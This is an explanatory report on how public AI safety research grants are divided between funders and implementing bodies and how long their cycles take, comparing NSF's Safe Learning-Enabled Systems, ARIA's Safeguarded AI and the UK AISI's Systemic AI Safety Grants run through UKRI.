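# Structures for fast public grant-making for AI safety research

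## Who does what in a public research grant, and where the time goes

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Governments fund some of this research through grants, which pay a university, non-profit or company for an agreed piece of work, with conditions attached. The United Kingdom, Canada and the United States now have public programmes of this kind.

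In many public research grants, two organisations share the work. A priority-setting body, such as a ministry or a government institute, decides what research it wants and controls the money for it. An implementing organisation, such as a research council or a charity, runs some or all of the grant cycle, from publishing a call for proposals to paying the selected projects. Governments hope that the implementing organisation will bring speed or expertise that they lack, but using one means that public money passes through an additional organisation.

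### The tasks in a grant

The UK Government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 015* (2021), the common rulebook for grants made by British departments, divides the work into six steps: design, market engagement (finding and informing possible applicants), assessment, award, monitoring, and a final review in which officials compare what the recipient spent and delivered with what it had agreed to. Splitting these steps further and adding budget control gives eleven tasks.

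| Task | What it involves | Who does it in a split programme |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Deciding which research questions the money is for | Normally the priority-setting body |
| Holding the budget | Securing the money and answering for its use | The priority-setting body |
| Writing the call | Drafting the public invitation, with its criteria, sums and deadline | Either; the priority-setting body usually approves the text |
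| Checking eligibility | Removing applications that break the rules of the call | Either |
| Review | Judging the quality of the proposals | Either |
| Final selection | Making the binding choice of projects | Either; programmes differ most here |
| Due diligence | Checking an applicant's identity, finances and fraud risk | Either |
| Contract | Agreeing and signing the terms of the grant | Either, given the legal power to sign |
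| Payment | Sending the money, at once or in instalments | Either |
| Monitoring | Following progress and spending | Either, but the priority-setting body must also watch the implementing organisation |
| Audit | Examining the accounts and controls | Someone independent of both |

Review is separate from final selection, in which whoever decides may follow or overrule the reviewers' advice. Review often has two stages. A quick first review, called a sift, cuts the applications to a shortlist, and an expert panel then compares and ranks those on the shortlist.

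### What a public body can hand over

The UK Government standard allows departments to use outside agents for grant-making, subject to approval, if the agents are competent and the two sides have clearly divided their responsibilities. The department must still answer for the spending. Every central government body has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, whom Parliament calls to account for the body's use of money. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025), the finance ministry's guide to public spending, that officer must also ensure that any bodies the organisation sponsors meet the same standards. If spending is improper or irregular, the department has to note it in its accounts, and a parliamentary committee may summon the officer to a public hearing. Under the Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual*, the officer can likewise delegate authority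 but cannot delegate or share the responsibilities.

Each British grant scheme needs one named senior official who is responsible for it from design to evaluation. According to the UK Government's *Senior Officer Responsible for a Grant* (2025), this holds even where a separate public body administers the scheme for a department, and that body should agree key decisions with the department where appropriate. HM Treasury lets departments spend up to set limits without its approval, but it must consent in advance to anything novel or contentious, however small the sum. A new kind of research fund could well count as novel or contentious, and an implementing organisation can do little to speed up the Treasury's decision.

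The European Commission's executive agencies, which carry out its spending programmes, may manage every phase of a project and award the grants themselves. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal portal, the Commission may not give them tasks that require discretion in "translating political choices into action". An agency can therefore choose projects but not decide what the programme is for. The Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* describes a 2011 US policy letter that requires federal agencies to ensure that only federal employees perform "inherently governmental" functions. How much of a grant cycle an American agency can delegate to outsiders therefore depends partly on which tasks count as inherently governmental.

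### The problem of the better-informed agent

Economists and political scientists use principal–agent theory to study the difficulty that arises when one party hands a task to another. The principal wants something done and has the money but not the skill, so an agent with the skill does the work on the principal's behalf. Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, trace the theory's use in science funding to the early 1990s, when Braun treated policy-makers as principals and funding agencies as their agents.

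The researcher, as the agent, knows far better than an official whether an experiment is worth running, how long it should take and whether last year's money really went to it. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, calls this asymmetry the central problem of science policy. He finds an example as early as 1884, when the geologist John Wesley Powell told a commission of the US Congress that the law could not directly control scientific work because the people doing it had to keep modifying it.

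Before the grant, the funder may pick the wrong applicant because it cannot tell who is able and willing to do what it wants (adverse selection). After the grant, the recipient may put in less effort or work on something else, because the funder cannot see what happens in the laboratory (moral hazard). Guston gives the example of "bootstrapping", where researchers hold back part of the money for one project and spend it on another, usually more exploratory one, which may be excellent science but is not what the funder paid for.

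A funder can respond by choosing more carefully, by monitoring, or by arranging the rewards so that the agent gains when the funder does. Guston compares monitoring to the way fire insurers investigate the causes of fires. American agencies share royalties with the inventors they fund, which gives the inventors a reason to produce something usable. Braun and Guston add competition, since a funder with several agents has something close to a market and each agent has less room to shirk. All of these measures take money or time.

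Monitoring does not settle the matter permanently either. Braun and Guston describe a game, analysed by van der Meulen in 1998, in which the funder chooses whether to trust or monitor the researcher, and the researcher chooses whether to comply. If the researcher complies, monitoring wastes effort, so the funder does better to trust. But once the funder trusts, the researcher can gain by working on something else, which gives the funder a reason to monitor, and monitoring makes the researcher comply again. No pair of choices is stable. Van der Meulen's solution is a long relationship, in which both sides can come to prefer cooperation because they will need each other again. A one-off fund run by a new intermediary can rely less on such a relationship.

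An implementing organisation also lengthens the chain of delegation, which Guston describes as running from voters to representatives, then to executive agencies, then to the researchers who receive grants. A split programme adds an intermediary between the agency and the researchers, so the priority-setting body has to worry about both. Braun argued in 1993, as Braun and Guston retell it, that the government's contract with a funding agency cannot be treated separately from the agency's contract with scientists. The agency needs scientists to do its job, becomes closely entangled with them, and may start to serve their interests over the government's. If the government then tightens its control, scientists change how they deal with the agency. The agency does best when it keeps some independence from both. Principals can shirk as well as agents, for example when a government pays its intermediary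 late or less than it promised.

*Principals, agents and research programmes* (2003), a paper on British and European research programmes, argues that the theory cannot capture the cumulative and collective effects of the relationships it describes. That seems a fair criticism of any attempt to explain how a whole field of research develops over decades, but the theory still identifies the right things to look at when deciding who should do which task in one grant cycle.

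Agency loss is one measure for judging how the work is split. It is the gap between what the principal would get from an agent who fully shared its aims and what it does get, including the cost of supervision. For example, a ministry that wants tests for deception in AI models might give a university consortium £10 million to distribute. If the consortium's reviewers prefer work that will publish well, £3 million might go to elegant theory with little bearing on testing. Even though nobody stole anything, the ministry would lose most of the value it wanted from that £3 million, plus the salary of the official who reads the quarterly reports.

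A conflict of interest exists when a person with a say in a decision also has a private stake in it. Suppose a member of the consortium's panel ranks a proposal from a laboratory that has just offered her a job. She has a conflict even if she scores the proposal fairly, because nobody else can verify that she did. Panelists usually handle a conflict by declaring it and leaving the room, which works well enough in a large field. In a small field, the people best able to judge a proposal may be its authors' colleagues, competitors or former students, and strictly excluding them can leave the panel without the expertise it needs.

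### How much the implementing organisation decides

In the most limited form of delegation, the implementing organisation handles only administration. It runs the application website, checks eligibility, prepares contracts and sends payments, while the public body that sets priorities reviews the proposals and chooses among them. The implementing organisation therefore has little discretion to misuse, but the public body needs enough technical staff to read every serious proposal, or enough outside reviewers it can call on quickly.

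Under a wider mandate, the implementing organisation also handles review. It recruits the specialists, runs the sift and the expert panel, and passes a ranked list to the priority-setting body for final selection. Officials no longer have to read every proposal, but at least one of them must know enough to notice when the ranking departs from the agenda. The handover can also cause delay, because the official who signs may start a second review of the same proposals if they do not trust the ranking.

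In the fullest form the implementing organisation makes the final selection as well. The public body sets the purpose and conditions beforehand and checks the results afterwards. One handover drops out of the cycle, and almost all of the public body's protection now lies in the choice of intermediary, the contract and the audit. (A public body can also skip the split and keep every task in-house, in which case it still faces the researchers' better information but not an intermediary's.)

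The EU regulation on executive agencies (EU Monitor copy) requires the Commission, before outsourcing, to weigh both the costs of coordination and checks and the gains in efficiency, and to consider the need to keep enough know-how inside. This is a sensible test for any of these arrangements. The need for in-house know-how is easy to neglect because a ministry can still contract an intermediary after all its own specialists have left, even though it can no longer judge whether the intermediary's shortlist is good.

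### Counting the days

Time to decision is the number of days from the closing date of a call to the funding decision. Time to money runs from the same closing date to either the first payment or the start of the project. The choice matters because British departments normally pay in arrears, on evidence of spending, so the first payment may come well after the project starts. Both measures leave out the time before the closing date, so a programme that spends a year getting its call approved and sixty days choosing projects will look quick on both.

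The following grant cycle is hypothetical. In the first version, each step starts only after the previous one ends. In the second, staff begin due diligence on all shortlisted applicants right after the sift, while reviewers are still reading the applications.

| Step | Days it takes | Day it ends, in sequence | Day it ends, due diligence alongside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check | 7 | 7 | 7 |
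| Sift | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| Expert review and panel | 42 | 63 | 63 |
| Final selection | 14 | 77 | 77 |
| Due diligence | 28 | 105 | 49 |
| Grant agreement | 21 | 126 | 98 |
| Payment set-up and project start | 14 | 140 | 112 |

Time to decision is 77 days either way. Time to money falls from 140 days to 112, and reviewers still have the same amount of time to review.

Running the checks alongside review means checking more organisations. If the sift leaves 60 applicants and the programme will fund 20, staff check 60 organisations instead of 20, and 40 of those checks are not needed. The programme saves the full 28 days shown in the table only if it has enough staff to do three times the work in the same 28 days. With the original staff, only 40 of the 60 checks are complete when the decision comes on day 77, and these cover perhaps 13 of the 20 winners. Checking the other seven takes about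 ten more days, which reduces the saving to roughly 18 days.

The UK Government standard recommends the slower order, in which the assessor arranges due diligence on the selected applicants after assessment and before award. The standard uses "should" for recommendations, including this one, and "shall" for requirements, so a department with a good reason could start earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, publishes a timetable for its Challenge Fund, which gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000. AISI's *Grants* page sets targets of two to four weeks from first application to shortlist, about two weeks for the applicant to complete a full proposal with help from an AISI researcher, and up to four more weeks for a decision. The total is eight to ten weeks, though this is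 a target and not a measured time. The timetable omits the time between decision and signing, when contract work is normally done, and then sets a kick-off meeting within two weeks of signing.

### What speed buys and what it can cost

The argument for making grants quickly is that AI models change while applications wait for a decision. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses METR's data to calculate that, for tasks the leading models complete 80% of the time, this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The doubling time is 4 months if a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, is included.

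If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) in *t* months. Over the 140-day cycle, which lasts 4.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.2. A team that proposed to study models capable of one-hour tasks would start work when models could do tasks of more than two hours. Over the 112-day cycle, the factor is 1.9.

That difference is real but modest, and the length of the project matters more. Models advance by another factor of eight during a year of research, so by the end they have advanced by a factor of about 18 with the slow cycle and 15 with the fast one. Cutting the project from twelve months to six would reduce the total factor to about 6, even with the slow cycle. The better argument for a fast cycle is probably that it lets a funder correct its agenda more often. Back-to-back cycles of 112 days give it more than three chances a year to do so, compared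 with two or three for cycles of 140 days.

The doubling time is also uncertain. AISI warns that task length predicts performance only inexactly, and its estimate of the doubling time on its own cybersecurity tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Some safety research, such as mathematical work on what a training method can guarantee, may not become outdated at this rate.

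The case against haste follows from the same gap in knowledge that makes delegation hard. Reviewers with little time learn less about each proposal and have to judge it on other grounds. Guston cites the theorist Stephen Turner, who says that patrons who cannot follow the science rely on trust, personal relations and public attestations. All of these favour applicants whom the reviewers already know. A short application window also favours established laboratories, which have half-written proposals and an office to cost them, over newcomers, who have neither. Haste also helps weak projects whose faults only a slow reading would find.

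Skipping competition would be faster still, and the UK Government standard allows an uncompeted grant in cases of extreme urgency. However, the urgency must have been unforeseeable and not caused by the department's own action or inaction. A department would struggle to claim this exception for a steady trend that a government institute itself publishes.

Whether a faster programme judges proposals less well therefore depends largely on which steps it shortens. Starting due diligence early, or getting a signature in two days instead of fourteen, does not weaken the review, but giving reviewers two weeks instead of six might. Funders can also change the method of review. For instance, they can use partial randomisation, drawing lots among proposals that reviewers find good enough but cannot rank reliably, or distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals.

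## One agency in both roles: the US National Science Foundation and the UK's ARIA

In the simplest arrangement, one public agency sets the agenda, runs the grant cycle and answers for the result, with no separate implementing organisation. Two agencies have funded AI safety research this way: the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research across most of the sciences, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious projects with a high risk of failure. Their programmes give a baseline for how long a grant takes without a second organisation.

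### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme on the safety of systems with machine-learning components. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, a US charitable funder, and Good Ventures, a foundation that Open Philanthropy advised. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers, so about a quarter of the total was private money. The negotiations took about a year, according to an announcement at the time. Time to decision and time to money both exclude that year, although it was probably the longest step in the programme.

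In its 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF asked for research that would let developers explain informally why a system is safe in unpredictable conditions and then support that explanation with rigorous evidence. The scope was broad and included robustness to rare events, monitoring for unexpected behaviour, and methods for inspecting a model's internal workings. NSF excluded work that would make systems safer only by improving their performance on standard tasks. It also excluded defences against deliberate attack, including much current research on "jailbreaks", which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards.

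NSF issued the call under its own rules, with four of its programme directors as contacts, and described the objective as building on the joint goals of all three partners. NSF did not record who drafted which part. After publication, the donors could watch the review and read anonymised reviews and panel summaries, but NSF ran the review and made the decisions. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. The donors could therefore influence the agenda while negotiating the agreement, but not the choice of projects. After the awards, they would receive the projects' annual and final reports.

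Only US universities and non-profit research organisations could apply, and proposals were limited to 15 pages. NSF offered grants of up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years for teams that would also experiment on a real system.

An NSF programme officer, who is a scientist or engineer, then chose outside reviewers for each proposal, usually between three and ten. The officer weighed their advice and made a recommendation to a division director, who approved or declined it. NSF aims to reach that decision within six months of the deadline, but the target doesn't include the time needed to issue the contract. A separate office first had to check the business and financial side, and only a grants officer there could commit money.

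The first deadline was 26 May 2023. NSF had planned nine awards and $10 million for the year, and made 11 awards worth $10.9 million. Mallon (2023) reported the results on 12 December in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, an article for the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. One of the projects, NSF's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, officially started on 1 December, 189 days after the deadline.

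The second round seems to have been slower. Its deadline was 16 January 2024, and one of its awards, NSF's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, started 259 days later, on 1 October. According to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, the university received $400,000 for it. One award from each round is too few to give an average, and a university may choose to start later than it has to. Still, both intervals are well above the 140 days of the slower hypothetical cycle described earlier.

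Judging by their titles and summaries, at most two of the 11 projects NSF funded in the first round were mainly about generative AI, one at Harvard and the other at UCLA and the University of Illinois. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or the control methods behind them. Reviewers may have been following the agenda, since the call listed autonomous systems, medicine and finance among its examples. But NSF used the same text for both deadlines, so applicants in January 2024 were answering a call it had written before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

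The call had no third deadline, and NSF now lists the programme as archived. (NSF also has a part in AI Forge, a later US programme in which a nonprofit runs the cycle.)

### NSF's own fast routes

NSF staff can award two types of small grant without outside review. RAPID grants are for urgent research, usually when data or equipment will soon be unavailable, such as after an earthquake. EAGER grants are for early work on untested ideas that could change a field. RAPID grants can be up to $200,000 over one year and EAGER grants up to $300,000 over two years, according to the 2024 edition of NSF's guide for applicants. Applicants must get a programme officer's agreement before they submit, so they avoid writing proposals that have no chance, and staff avoid reading them.

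Neither route is specific to AI safety, though some safety work could qualify. A team that wanted to study a model before its developer withdrew it would have a decent case for a RAPID grant. A team that cited only the fast pace of AI would have a weaker case, much as a British department would struggle to claim extreme urgency for a steady trend. An EAGER grant suits an unusual new idea better than the next step in an established line of work.

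The ceilings also limit what these grants can replace. The average first-round award in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was about $1 million. To spend $20 million through EAGER, NSF would have needed at least 67 grants, each judged separately by staff, with no outside panel to compare the proposals. The fast routes probably work best as a supplement to a larger programme, for small projects that cannot wait for its next deadline.

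### How a programme director chooses at ARIA

ARIA gives staff discretion over much larger sums. It hires programme directors, usually scientists or engineers, who each write a "thesis" setting out what their programme should achieve and why it might work, and then direct the choice of projects. ARIA's main AI safety effort is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple. The agency also backs the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs.

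Dalrymple originally argued that mathematical proof could make powerful AI safe enough for critical systems such as power grids. Researchers would build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks other AI agents against a model of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe. The programme had three parts: tools for writing the models and proofs, machine learning to help produce them, and applications.

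ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a £5.4 million call for about ten pilot applications, describes the selection process. Staff first screened proposals for scope and format, and checked identity, conflicts of interest and national security risks. The programme director and technical reviewers from inside and outside ARIA then judged them on six criteria, including whether the idea differed from work elsewhere and whether the team had "intrinsic motivation". ARIA wanted proposals to "spike", meaning that great strength on some criteria could make up for weakness on others. The director was to consider the balance of the portfolio as well as the merit of each project, and had to justify the selections internally before they became final.

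ARIA's process resembles NSF's in that both agencies use outside experts only as advisers. But at NSF, the officer who has read the reviews makes a recommendation to someone else, and a further office controls the money. ARIA makes its director responsible for the agenda, the review and the portfolio, and the main check on a bad choice is a conversation with colleagues.

### How long the calls took

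ARIA publishes its target dates. The table compares these with the start dates of the two NSF awards for which they are known, measuring every interval from the closing date.

| Call | Money | Closing date | Decision | Signature or start | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, first round | $10.9m | 26 May 2023 | Target of six months | 189 days | Start of one award |
| NSF, second round | $10m planned | 16 January 2024 | Target of six months | 259 days | Start of one award |
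| ARIA, pilot applications | £5.4m | 2 October 2024 | 47 days | Signature within 103 days | Plan |
| ARIA, software tools | £14.2m | 9 April 2025 | No date found | Start after about 8 weeks | Plan |
| ARIA, cybersecurity | £20m | 1 July 2026 | 30 days | Start after 62 days | Plan |

The dates for the tools come from ARIA (2025), and those for cybersecurity from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The ARIA rows show planned dates, which may slip, so they are best read as lower bounds. Even so, the cybersecurity call would have to take three times as long as planned to be as slow as the faster of the two NSF awards. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.4 in 62 days and 4.4 in 259 days.

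Some of ARIA's speed comes from procedures that have little to do with the director's discretion. Its proposals could be up to four pages long in 2024 and are three to five pages in 2026, compared with 15 at NSF. It does not negotiate its standard terms. ARIA does due diligence at the same time as the talks on milestones and budget, and the 2026 call allows four weeks for both, half as long as in 2024. NSF or any other funder could copy most of these practices without giving up its panels.

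ARIA also leaves some of its checking until after the award. In the 2024 call it planned to meet every team quarterly, whereas NSF asks for a report once a year. The 2025 call for tools included a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months, when ARIA could stop the work. A funder that can stop a project early doesn't need to be as certain at the start, provided its staff can tell when a project is failing and are willing to say so.

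### How ARIA redirected the programme

In 2025 ARIA planned to spend £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, on one new non-profit organisation that would develop the machine learning. It ran the competition in two phases. In the first, ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Other teams could also compete in the second phase, which closed on 1 October 2025.

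ARIA never made the award. Dalrymple described the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the needed capabilities would soon arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should just stop. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and they then called the chief executive, who also agreed.

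Few public funders could abandon an £18 million competition that easily. The decision kept ARIA from spending the money on work that its own director now valued much less, whereas a panel scoring the proposals against the published criteria might well have picked a winner. But teams had spent months on their applications, partly at public expense, and three or four people inside ARIA made the decision based on a forecast.

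A benchmark cited in ARIA's 2026 call gives some support to the forecast. General-purpose language models wrote programs along with proofs that the programs met their specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, one of the programming languages tested, but only 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. So general-purpose models could already do part of the work, but the results do not show whether an £18 million team would have done much better.

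ARIA then moved the £18 million to the software tools. It also cancelled the second phase of the applications work, for which it had planned more than £8 million, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

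The new focus is on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software always behaves as its specification requires. ARIA had left verified software out of the applications work in its 2024 call because AI researchers already saw it as "possible and valuable". Two years later, it was the centre of a £20 million call. The reversal may well be right, given how much better AI has become at finding security flaws. But it shows that a programme's priorities can change substantially when a director can rewrite the thesis, so applicants cannot rely on them much.

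### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The cybersecurity call has room for three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and one "red team", which attacks it. They work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attack and one of review, after which each blue team agrees a new target with ARIA. ARIA can therefore redirect the work every two months without holding another competition, which gives it much of the benefit of a faster grant cycle.

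ARIA planned to tell applicants the results by 31 July 2026 and to start projects on 1 September. It has not yet named the winners, and says on its funding page that it will announce them "in the coming months". It is therefore unclear from the published record whether ARIA met this timetable, its fastest so far.

The call remains open to more blue teams. ARIA first expected to review late applications about once a month but now reviews them in quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* gives 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off. Even if the process took only 62 days, a team applying then would start around New Year. It would have about 11 months before the projects end in November 2027, compared with 15 for teams that started on time.

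ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, states that the earlier grants for pilot applications will run to their scheduled end, with extensions possible for a few, and that contracts for the tools are unchanged. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theory projects as closed and others as active. In May 2026 the tools were fully funded, but ARIA still had money to allocate for applications.

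### ARIA's legal exemptions

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 gives ARIA more freedom than most public bodies have. It allows ARIA to give particular weight to large potential benefits even when the risk of failure is high. It also exempts ARIA from the normal public procurement rules and leaves it outside the Freedom of Information Act 2000, under which anyone can ask a public body for the records it holds.

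The procurement exemption probably explains little of ARIA's speed in making grants. Procurement law covers purchases, and a true grant is not a purchase, so other public funders can also award grants without a formal tender. The exemption helps more when ARIA buys a service, such as the red team's work, for which it plans to pay £2 million to £3 million under a commercial contract. The exemption also lets ARIA choose between a grant and a contract without working through different rules for each. ARIA still advertised its first Safeguarded AI call on the government's public tender website.

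The information exemption drew more criticism. While the bill was before Parliament in 2021, opposition MPs and the Campaign for Freedom of Information, a pressure group, argued that a body spending £800 million of public money should have to answer freedom of information requests. DARPA, the US defence research agency that inspired ARIA, has to answer them under the equivalent American law. The critics added that the British law already protects commercially sensitive information. Ministers replied that ARIA would be small and that handling requests would distract it from its work. They also pointed to other safeguards, including an annual report to Parliament and a National Audit Office audit of its accounts.

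The ministers' reply is more convincing about money than about selection. An audit can establish whether ARIA paid the right people the right amounts. It would not usually reveal that a director had rejected the proposal every reviewer liked best, or funded one they all disliked. ARIA may want its directors to make such choices, but outsiders have no legal right to request the records that would show whether the choices were good.

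ARIA publishes a fair amount voluntarily. Its calls state the criteria and the timetable, its website lists the funded projects, and Dalrymple's account of the cancelled competition is unusually frank. NSF treats reviews as confidential and does not release them to the public, but it must answer freedom of information requests. It also sends every applicant an explanation of the decision and the full text of the reviews, without the reviewers' names, so an applicant who thinks the reviewers misread the proposal has something specific to object to.

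### What each agency gives up

NSF's process involves enough people in each decision that one person's mistake or favouritism has limited effect. But it is slow, and the agenda is hard to change once the call is out. The process may also favour work that established fields already know how to judge. That would fit the number of robotics and control projects in the first round, though 11 awards are too few to be sure.

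ARIA depends much more on having the right director. That person has to understand the technical work well enough to overrule outside reviewers, and notice when their own thesis has gone out of date. Dalrymple apparently did notice, and his colleagues helped him act on it. A director more attached to the original plan could have spent the £18 million with just as little resistance. ARIA also had a successor who already knew the programme, which a public body hiring its first AI safety specialist would not have.

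Conflicts of interest are also harder to manage in this model. ARIA requires directors and reviewers to withdraw from any decision where they have a real or apparent conflict. An NSF panel can usually continue without one member, but when an ARIA director withdraws, the decision has to be made without the person whose judgement the whole process relies on. In a field as small as formal verification for AI, the director is likely to know many of the strongest applicants.

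## The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants: a research council runs the review

AISI chose the subject and the winners of its first grant scheme. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a much larger organisation and the country's main public funder of research, did most of the work in between. Two parts of UKRI handled it, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. The table shows who did what, based mostly on AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a list of questions and answers for applicants.

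| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | AISI |
| Holding the budget | AISI, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Writing the call | AISI, in partnership with UKRI |
| Eligibility | UKRI's existing rules applied |
| Review | Outside reviewers and an expert panel, organised by EPSRC and Innovate UK |
| Final selection | AISI, on the panel's recommendations |
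| Due diligence | UKRI collected the information; lead organisations checked their own foreign partners |
| Contract and payment | UKRI |
| Monitoring | AISI and EPSRC together |
| Audit of grant holders | UKRI's routine checks |

### A deliberately broad subject

Systemic AI safety means protecting society and its infrastructure from harm that AI could do once people use it. AISI contrasted it with model safety, which means making the models themselves safer. *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, the UK government's May 2024 announcement of the programme, used fake images as an example. A systemic project would try to stop online platforms from spreading them, rather than stop AI models from producing them.

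Shahar Avin, an AI safety specialist on secondment, and Christopher Summerfield, one of the institute's research directors, led the programme inside AISI. They wanted work on risks that might arise within two to five years in almost any sector, including finance, health, education, law and the media. AISI also included risks that could emerge when AI agents from different developers interact. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024) lists sample questions for applicants on topics including overreliance, such as when many companies depend on an AI system that suddenly becomes unavailable.

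The call was broad partly because AISI knew little about the field. It wanted ideas about which risks mattered most, and it wanted to fund groups it had "little awareness of or so far underestimated". That is a good reason to hold an open call with outside reviewers, since a small institute cannot easily rank work in a field it is still discovering. But the breadth also weakened the control a funder normally gets from setting the agenda. Almost any competent proposal about AI and society could fit the call, so AISI influenced the portfolio mainly at final selection.

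### What UKRI gave AISI

The most obvious benefit was access to reviewers. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) invited volunteers from universities, companies, charities and its existing pool of peer reviewers, and asked each for about three hours. More than 150 people took part in the sift. If each spent the expected three hours, they did at least 450 hours of reading in five and a half working days. To match that, AISI would have needed about 11 people working on it full-time, with knowledge of subjects as different as hospital software and telecom networks.

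UKRI also had contracts and a payment system ready, so AISI, which had never run a grant scheme, did not have to draft an agreement or set up payments to 20 recipients. British universities already hold many grants on UKRI's standard terms, so their lawyers had little new to review. UKRI would pay the lead organisation directly.

Neither the call nor the guidance for applicants gives the amount UKRI charged for this work, if any, so the price of the arrangement cannot be compared with the cost of hiring a grants team inside AISI.

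### What came with UKRI's systems

Because the grants ran through UKRI, applicants had to meet its eligibility rules. The project lead had to work for a UK organisation eligible for UKRI funding, or for a non-academic organisation that could legally receive government subsidies, so researchers with no employer could not apply. Applicants also had to finish early enough for their organisation to complete its internal approvals before the deadline.

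Foreign researchers could join as co-leads but could not lead a project, and at most 30% of a grant could go to international partners. The UK lead organisation had to pass on the partners' share and check that the partners were suitable. This arrangement came from a UKRI policy that does not cover Innovate UK, so a company applying through Innovate UK apparently could not use it. For subcontracted work, UKRI would normally pay 80% of the full economic cost, which includes overheads as well as direct spending.

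These rules suit universities with research offices better than small non-profits or independent researchers, who do quite a lot of AI safety research. Universities are the first-named organisation on 17 of the 20 projects AISI selected. The first-named organisations on the other three are the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for AI), Newton's Tree (a medical AI company) and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (a regulator). Only two projects list a foreign organisation. AISI has not published a breakdown of the applicants, so it is unclear how much of this pattern the eligibility rules caused. AISI accepts applications from eligible institutions abroad for its later Challenge Fund, which it runs itself.

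The programme added five conditions to UKRI's standard terms. Grant holders had to report on progress and spending every quarter, attend regular meetings and AISI's workshops, and write a final report. They had to give notice immediately if their spending differed from the agreed annual profile by more than 5%, which is £10,000 on a £200,000 grant. UKRI and AISI could suspend a grant if the reports were late or poor. They would not cover any overspend, and would extend a grant only in exceptional circumstances under equality law.

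The ban on extensions probably has more to do with annual government budgets than with research. AISI would choose the winners in mid-January and projects would start on 5 February, but a university can rarely hire a researcher in three weeks. Without an extension, a team that needed to recruit would lose part of its 12 months, whereas a large laboratory could move someone over from another project. This seems like a real drawback for a programme that hoped to find unfamiliar groups.

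### The calendar

AISI originally called the programme "fast grants". On 22 May 2024, AISI promised in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* to invite proposals "shortly". The call opened 146 days later, and its name no longer included "fast". The dates below come mainly from *Systemic Safety Grants*, AISI's entry in the government's online list of grants.

| Event | Date | Days after closing | Kind of evidence |
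|---|---|---|---|
| Programme announced | 22 May 2024 | –188 | Record |
| Call opened | 15 October 2024 | –42 | Record |
| Call closed | 26 November 2024 | 0 | Published deadline |
| Outside reviewers did the sift | 28 November to 5 December | 2 to 9 | Plan |
| Applicants heard the result of the sift | By mid-December | About 19 | Plan |
| Shortlisted applicants sent full budgets | By 9 January 2025 | 44 | Published deadline |
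| AISI made the final selection | By mid-January | About 50 | Plan |
| Projects started | 5 February 2025 | 71 | Plan |
| AISI published the winners | Between 14 February and 25 April 2025 | 80 to 150 | Inferred |

The planned time to decision was about 50 days, and the planned time to money was 71. The 71 days is only slightly longer than the 62 ARIA planned for its cybersecurity call, and far shorter than the 189 and 259 days that two NSF awards took. If the plan had held, adding a second organisation would have delayed AISI's grants very little.

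The schedule seems to have slipped, although by how much is uncertain. The UK government's launch press release, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, gave the end of January as the date for confirming the winners, about two weeks after AISI's own target for the decision. AISI's notice naming the winners, *Strengthening AI resilience*, is undated, but it uses the name that the institute adopted on 14 February 2025, and it was online by 25 April. AISI therefore announced the results between 80 and 150 days after the application deadline.

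These limits apply to the announcement, and AISI may have told the winners privately some weeks earlier, since departments often hold back good news until it suits a minister or a press office. But AISI wrote in the notice that the projects would produce results over "the next 12 months", which suggests that they had only recently begun. Neither the notice nor the winners' announcements from King's College London and Oxford include the date of the decision or of the first payment. The decision probably took between 50 and 150 days, and the first payment probably took more than 71 days.

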